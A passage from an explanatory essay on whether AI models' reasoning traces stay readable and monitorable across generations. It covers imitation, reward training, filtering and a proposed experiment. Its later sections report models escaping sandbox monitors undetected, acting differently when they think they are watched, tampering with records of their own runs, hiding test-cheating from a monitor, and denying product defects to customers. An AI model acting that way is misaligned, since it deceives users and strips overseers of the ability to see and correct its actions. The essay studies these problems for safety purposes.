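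drift of the new model = drift of its predecessor + how much less likely the new model makes human text than its predecessor did

If the new model copies perfectly, it adds no drift but keeps its predecessor's. If each copy adds 0.1, drift rises by 1 after ten generations and by 10 after a hundred. Each generation's drift still has a finite limit, but that limit shifts with the previous model, so imitation alone no longer keeps the models close to human language.

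The added part can also be negative. A fresh base model trained mostly on human text may be more likely than its teacher to write as people do, which would pull the line of models back towards the learner's prior. In that case, pretraining keeps the reasoning readable, and imitating the teacher makes it less so.

A developer can restore the tie to human language by adding human-written reasoning to every dataset. If it makes up a share α of the examples, no human text can be more than 1/α times rarer in the dataset than in human language, so the dataset's distance from human language can't exceed ln(1/α). With 10% human text, the maximum is 2.3, however many generations have passed. The added text also prevents the enormous ratios that can make the original limit meaningless. But the new limit is a weak guarantee of readability, since a model that wrote gibberish nine times out of ten and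 otherwise wrote like a person would also have a distance of 2.3.

Students may copy a teacher's reasoning unevenly. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained several base models on 20,480 correct mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the students wrote very long traces that kept returning to unproductive approaches. With more training, their traces became shorter and their answers better. The stronger students learned procedures such as backtracking, while the weaker ones mostly copied the length. A short cold start or a weak student could therefore lead to a less useful style than the teacher's, even without reward training.

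Most developers also run a round of RLVR between imitation stages. In principle this round can add any amount of drift, and the next model learns from the result. How much it adds in practice depends on how far RLVR moves a model from its starting point.

### RL's Razor

Reward training may change a model less than imitation does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with RL and SFT separately. At the same level of performance on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their ability on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost a good deal. How much a model forgot depended closely on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task.

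Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point because it trains the model on its own outputs. Suppose a model solves a problem with a clear trace 60% of the time and a terse trace 20% of the time, and fails in the remaining 20%. If training removes the failures, the shares become 75% and 25%, and clear traces are still three times as common as terse ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, this filtering gives the one closest to the original. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a standard form of reinforcement learning ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model. SFT instead pulls a model towards the training examples, however far they are from what the model already produces.

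*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own outputs. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new examples for each pass through the training data, but examples written only once by the original model were not enough. Traces from a predecessor are normally even further from what a student would write, which may be one reason students take on their teachers' styles so readily.

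These results favour persistence, because a style set by the cold start should survive RLVR if the model can already solve many of the problems in that style. But RL's Razor concerns distance from the starting model, so if that model already writes in a dialect, staying close to it preserves the dialect. On problems that the model can't yet solve, even the nearest solution may be far from the starting model, so RL's Razor is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's account of Llama and Gemma. Shenfeld and colleagues note that their findings may not hold for the largest models.

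Shenfeld and colleagues also used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, and it roughly matched RL models in how much it learned and how much it forgot. A teacher that has stayed close to the model it started from can therefore pass on this closeness through imitation.

### When a style goes along with correct answers

In the example above, clear and terse traces are equally useful once they reach the right answer. A reward for correct answers can still change a style if that style is more common among successful traces. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

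change in the average trait = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which training multiplies the output's probability. Their covariance, Cov, is positive when outputs with more of the trait become more likely. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score depends on the model's internal state. This term is zero for legibility because changing the model doesn't change how legible a given text is.

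Suppose that half of a model's traces are legible, and that legible traces reach the right answer 50% of the time and terse ones 60%. If training keeps only the correct traces, whether or not they are legible, the legible share falls from 50% to 45.5%. Repeating this with new problems each round brings the share down to 14% after ten rounds, or up to 86% if the success rates are reversed.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The equation closely predicted the change.

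Jose found that more legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others, so even the direction of the effect on legibility is uncertain. Reward training could make traces more or less readable, depending on which problems a developer chooses.

### Reward training that improves monitorability

RLVR can also make models easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026) used RLVR on several kinds of data to train two models that had already been through a cold start, Qwen3-4B and the smallest of R1's distilled students. They mainly tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a planted hint had influenced the answer, and scored the results with g-mean².

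| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use each model's highest score in that period. Greater ability doesn't explain them well, since monitorability was only weakly and inconsistently related to performance. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. A model that attends more to the prompt may be more likely to mention a hint, even if its prose is no clearer.

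The study is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's results because it measured monitorability rather than legibility, and its models could already reason, whereas Llama and Gemma were learning to. Xiong and colleagues also found that training on very hard problems produced negligible gains, which fits the idea that reward training helps readers less when a model has to discover something new.

The type of training data made a large difference even late in training. In one test, Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on mathematics, code and science, then for another 600 on instruction following. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.64, compared with 0.54 without instruction following, and R1's student reached 0.57, compared with 0.42. A developer could add an instruction-following stage to each generation without scoring the reasoning, although these tests did not measure whether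 it also increases controllability.

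## What the cases share, and what would decide between the explanations

In most of these cases the developer changed several things at once, so comparing any single pair of models cannot isolate one cause. The table compares the cases. A dash means the model inherited no traces.

| Case | How the style was passed on | Were the traces filtered? | Reward training afterwards | Had direct pressure stopped? | Legibility |
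|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | – | – | 10,400 steps | There was none | Poor, according to DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT on edited traces, twice | Heavily | Two rounds | No: language reward | Mostly readable in the rerun |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter test model | SFT on R1's cold-start data | Heavily | One round | Yes, in the run without the language reward | More language mixing |
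| R1's distilled students | SFT on 800,000 examples | Yes | None | Yes | No reliable score |
| o3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Large-scale | Unclear, and SFT also shaped the reasoning | New word meanings, then repetitive loops |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | o3's traces or weights, by inference | Not disclosed | Large-scale | Unclear | Some of o3's odd words |
| Claude Mythos Preview | SFT on earlier models' transcripts | Partly | Amount not disclosed | No: accidental, in 5.1% of episodes | Readable, on indirect evidence |
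| Llama and Gemma in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* | – | – | One run each | There was none | Worse than after SFT |
| Qwen in the same study | – | – | One run | There was none | Same as after SFT |

No case combines unedited traces, long reward training, no direct pressure and a proper legibility score. DeepSeek's test model comes closest, but it is small, and DeepSeek measured only its language mixing.

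Something besides correct answers influenced the reasoning of R1 and Mythos Preview, the most readable of the large models. R1-Zero had no such influence and was hard to read. o3 doesn't fit this pattern, because its repetition got worse after OpenAI applied SFT to its reasoning. R1 differs from R1-Zero in its cold start, filtering and language reward, so people who disagree about the cause have all been able to cite R1.

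### Is readable reasoning the default?

Perhaps reasoning that starts out readable tends to stay readable, because imitation sets the style and reward training stays near it by strengthening what the model already does. Two pseudonymous writers, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist, defended versions of this view in an online exchange in 2026. 1a3orn regards o3's repetitions as a fault in OpenAI's training, and thinks that better reward training would have made the model both more readable and more capable. nostalgebraist, who reran Jose's test of R1, makes the weaker claim that, at current levels of ability, the need to solve problems doesn't push models strongly towards plain language or away from it, so the outcome depends on the starting point and on messy details of the training.

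Their best evidence is that o3 stands out. nostalgebraist has read traces from many families of models, including some models more capable than o3, and found nothing as strange outside OpenAI. If ordinary reward training led to such a dialect, some company that cared little about legibility should have ended up with one by now. DeepSeek came close to testing this with R1-Zero, whose traces nostalgebraist still finds easier to read than o3's. Xiong and colleagues also found that RLVR can make models easier to monitor after a cold start, although allowing longer reasoning during training reduced that improvement even where it raised performance.

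If this view is right, a new model that learns from readable traces should keep its reasoning readable through its own reward training. A model that learns from o3's traces should keep using o3's words until somebody changes the training examples.

Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote OpenAI's post on metagaming, thinks drift is the default because nothing keeps the meanings of words fixed when training rewards only outcomes. Meanings shift as they do in a person's private notes or among people cut off from other speakers. The length penalties that many developers use then compress the text further. His evidence includes R1-Zero's mixed languages, the script mixing in GPT-5.3-Codex, and above all the changes in o3's vocabulary before any safety training. The theorems on language drift show that RLVR permits such changes, but not that it usually causes them.

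Schoen expects that inexpensive countermeasures would work against drift if companies applied them with discipline, and he doesn't claim that models invent an alien language. But his view implies that fluent, friendly reasoning is a sign that something has influenced the text, whether or not the company has disclosed it. He suspects that Claude's reasoning has always been influenced in this way by spillover from its answers and traces from older models. He would expect a later Claude model's reasoning to become harder to read if Anthropic removed all of these influences. He would also expect a new line of models to develop odd usages of its own.

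Research on iterated learning suggests that the learner's prior determines where an inherited style ends up. Each new base model pulls the style towards the language it was already likely to produce. Developers train base models mostly on human writing, so most styles end up near ordinary language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites work in which reasoning slid back into the model's dominant language as reward training went on. In one small model, rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it without reducing accuracy. Schoen would also expect a style to change when nothing maintains it. But these models returned to a familiar language instead of developing new usage, which fits the explanation based on the prior better.

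o3 is the hard case for this explanation, because hardly anyone uses "overshadow" as a noun. The prior could still matter for its successors. If OpenAI started from a fresh base model and gave it only a few of o3's traces, the dialect should fade. With many thousands of traces, it would fade too slowly to notice.

### Could any model count against drift?

nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's view can absorb any observation. An illegible model counts as evidence of drift, while a legible one must have had countermeasures, which outsiders can't check. R1 has played both parts. Schoen first cited its high illegibility score in Jose's study. When nostalgebraist replied that R1 is normally readable, Schoen pointed out that DeepSeek had edited its cold-start traces and rewarded consistent language. The known case of SFT on o3's reasoning also went the wrong way, so one can't assume that pressure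 on a chain of thought makes it easier to read.

Schoen replied that R1-Zero is the fair test because DeepSeek trained it without the countermeasures, and DeepSeek found R1-Zero's text hard to read. He also distinguishes SFT that happens to cause repetitive loops from a reward for pleasant reasoning. His view implies that no model's words will keep their meanings through extensive outcome-based training if nothing else acts on its reasoning, and he knows of no counterexample.

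The objection is sound when applied to inferences from closed models. If a company keeps its training secret, the readability of its model's reasoning can't be evidence against drift, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence for drift either. But the objection doesn't apply to models with public training records. Qwen, in the comparison of RLVR with SFT, is a possible but weak counterexample, because much of what it learned was when to stop writing.

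The good-start view has the same weakness. Its defenders can blame any model's illegible reasoning on a bad start or a fault in the training, and Schoen complains that nobody who holds the view predicted the script mixing in GPT-5.3-Codex. More excerpts from closed models are unlikely to show which explanation is right.

### How much a filter could do

Even if drift is the default, a developer might control it by filtering traces before the next model learns from them. A simple example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of a model's traces are opaque, meaning they contain words whose sense a reader can't work out. Each new model copies its predecessor's mix of traces exactly. A round of reward training then turns 5% of the clean traces opaque and makes none of the opaque ones clean.

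Without a filter, the share of clean traces is multiplied by 0.95 in each generation. After ten generations it is 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 54%, and the other 46% of traces are opaque. If the developer removes 80% of the opaque traces before each round of copying, the share of clean traces soon stops changing.

| Generation | Opaque, copied unfiltered | Opaque, with the 80% filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
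| 1 | 15% | 7% |
| 2 | 19% | 6% |
| 5 | 30% | 6% |
| 10 | 46% | 6% |
| In the long run | 100% | 6% |

The level at which it settles has a simple formula. Let *c* be the share of clean traces that reward training turns opaque, and *f* the share of opaque traces that the filter removes. A model with an opaque share *p* passes on (1 − *f*)*p* opaque traces for every 1 − *p* clean ones. After copying and reward training, the new share equals the old one when:

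*p* = *c* / *f*

With the 80% filter, the opaque share settles at 0.05 / 0.8, or 6.25%. A filter that removed only a tenth of the opaque traces would let the share rise to 50%, and one that removed a twentieth or less would give no lasting protection. Starting late does surprisingly little lasting harm. If the developer adds the 80% filter after ten unfiltered generations, the opaque share falls from 46% to 19%, then 9%, then 7% over the next three generations.

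The model leaves out opaque usage that the filter can't recognise, such as o3's "scoreboard". Suppose the original opaque traces are all of an obvious kind, but 5% of clean traces turn opaque in each round, and one-fifth of those are of a kind the filter always misses. After ten generations, the obvious kind has fallen to about 4% of traces, but the hidden kind has reached 11% and is still rising. A developer who measured legibility with the same tool used for filtering would see only the fall in the obvious kind.

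It also leaves out the learner's prior. If each new model rewrote a fifth of the opaque traces in plain words as it learned, the opaque share without filtering would level off at about 21% instead of rising towards 100%. Engels and Nanda's experiments suggest that students may also pick up a teacher's habits from the traces that pass the filter. Since reasoning tends to be less legible on harder questions, a strict filter could remove many of the hardest problems from the training data.

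### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results for a line of models whose whole training is known. A research group could start with an open base model of about 8 billion parameters, preferably one pretrained on text that predates chatbots, so that its prior comes from human writing.

The group would need two sets of starting traces containing the same correct solutions, with identical steps and answers. One set would be in plain English. The other would be in an invented dialect that uses familiar words in new senses and omits most connecting phrases. Any later difference between the lines of models would then come from the style.

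Each generation would work as follows:

1. Train a fresh copy of the base model on several thousand traces from the previous generation.
2. In half of the lines, continue with RLVR on new problems. In the other half, skip this step.
3. Have the model write traces for another set of problems.
4. In half of the lines, filter these traces with a judge model. In the other half, pass on a random sample.
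5. In half of the lines, replace 10% of the sample with human-written solutions.

Two kinds of starting traces and three two-way choices about training give 16 conditions. Running each for six generations with five random seeds would take 480 rounds of training, half of which would include RLVR. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports about 78 GPU-hours for each arm of its reward training on a Qwen model. At that rate, the RLVR would take about 19,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a hundred days on a machine with eight GPUs.

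The reward should depend only on a final number or a short piece of code. If a grader scored the tone of prose answers, the effects of that training could spill over into the reasoning and keep it readable, which would spoil the comparison.

Legibility and monitorability need separate measures. To measure legibility, the group could use the 0–4 rubric, the test with small reader models, and human readers for a random sample. It should not use the judge that did the filtering. Guan and colleagues have released the code for g-mean² and most of OpenAI's test sets, which the group could use to measure monitorability. They found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, so the group should compare traces of similar length. It should also test how many problems each model can solve without writing out its reasoning.

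| Result in the unfiltered lines without human text | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| After RLVR, the plain line stays plain and the dialect line keeps its dialect | A good start is enough |
| The plain line becomes harder to read with RLVR but not without it, and separate runs develop different usages | Drift is the default |
| The two lines approach the same style even without RLVR, and do so faster when each model sees fewer traces | The learner's prior decides |
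| Legibility holds steady while monitorability falls | None of the three, since the problem isn't style |

A mixed result is likely. If the dialect line becomes more readable only when it goes through RLVR, plain language probably helps the model solve problems, as 1a3orn expects. Repeating part of the experiment with a different base model would test the prior more directly, because the lines should then settle on a different style. The filtered lines and those with human text matter less for the theoretical dispute, but they would show developers which precaution works and how much it reduces accuracy.

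A small model might not drift even if a much larger one would, so stable results would weaken Schoen's view less than clear drift would support it. The group could reduce this problem by giving some lines ten times as much reward training and checking whether legibility falls with more training.

### What the AI Security Institute found

Companies can't wait for such an experiment, because monitoring is already becoming less reliable for reasons that have little to do with style. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that models would probably become harder to oversee unless someone acted to prevent it. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that this was happening.

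One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had solved only problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes. The model doesn't need a chain of thought for problems within this range, so an overseer could be reading clear prose that has little to do with how the model found the answer. draganover wants every leading company to follow OpenAI in publishing how this ability changes as its base models get better at predicting text.

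AISI calls the newest model in its tests DERWENT and hasn't said who made it. In the institute's sandbox test, where the monitor saw only actions, DERWENT escaped without raising an alarm in 32% of the episodes in which it tried to escape. That was below Claude Mythos 5.2's 45% but well above the rates of earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

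Models also seem to behave differently when they think someone is watching. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once it told them about a monitor. In the proposed experiment, too, a model that recognises a monitorability test could reason more openly, or more briefly, than it does in normal use.

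The reasoning of OpenAI's agents stayed transparent even when they tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. METR found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

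### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Companies have mostly tried to protect the chain of thought by not training it directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), for example, advises developers, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output.

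For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* chains of thought, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each followed by an output, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ. The reward for pair *i* compares how likely the output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is, on average, after all *n* of them:

*r*ᵢ = (1 / length of *o*ᵢ) × [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log (average over *k* of *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

Suppose there are four traces and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four traces, the reward is zero, because the reasoning adds no information about the output beyond what the prompt gives. Averaged over many samples, the reward estimates the conditional mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning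 reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

Anwar and colleagues cap the reward so that training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the traces. They also limit how far the model's outputs after a given trace can move from the original model's. Without this limit, the model could earn the reward by using a private code in which each odd phrase reliably led to a particular answer.

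The method puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, but it uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback about how to fool one. It also doesn't score the wording, which could be a weakness for a model like o3. The limit preserves whatever a phrase already means to the model, so it would protect an existing dialect just as it would protect plain English.

The researchers first tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B after training it to reason more briefly. They used a judge model to score coverage and legibility from 0 to 4, then took the geometric mean of the two scores. On GPQA Diamond, the training for brevity had lowered this mean from 3.79 to 3.48. Their method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, which were not used in the training, it recovered 24% of the loss.

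A second test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor. In the table, a hack is a solution that passes the tests the model can see but fails hidden ones. The last column is calculated from the average rates.

| Training | Hacks | Correct solutions | Hacks caught | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
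| New reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| New reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the limit because it solves more problems and raises few false alarms, although the version without it has the higher g-mean². Even with the limit, the monitor missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Only some of these became easier to see, and most of the improvement came from the model moving towards reasoning that already led it to correct code. That shift is good for the developer, but it's different from teaching a model to be open about cheating.

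The results were better for a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to deny product defects to customers. Its training documents described the concealment and a monitor watching for it, but contained no examples of obscure reasoning. The new stage reduced denials from 56% to 25% of cases with a defect, and the share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 40% to 93%.

The method also made one of R1's distilled students easier to monitor, although nobody had deliberately made that model harder to monitor. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting unsafe responses rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. The gains on two other benchmarks were three to five points. Bakker and Anwar (2026) also report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that reasoning and output became more consistent across the settings they tested.

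There is less evidence that the reasoning came to matter more for the answer. On ethical questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that changed the likely answer rose from 15% to 18%, but the margins of error overlapped widely and the traces became nearly twice as long. More encouragingly, the method didn't meaningfully increase controllability on graduate-level science questions once the researchers accounted for length.

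*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports gains from three other methods: SFT, a reward based on a monitor's judgement, and self-distillation. The gains varied between models and tasks, and the paper cautions that higher scores don't establish that the reasoning is more faithful.

Anwar and colleagues haven't tested whether their gains survive later training, which is what matters most for a line of models. The generational experiment could test this with an added condition. Researchers would apply the new stage only to the first model, train its successors by imitation and RLVR, and measure how many generations the gain lasts.
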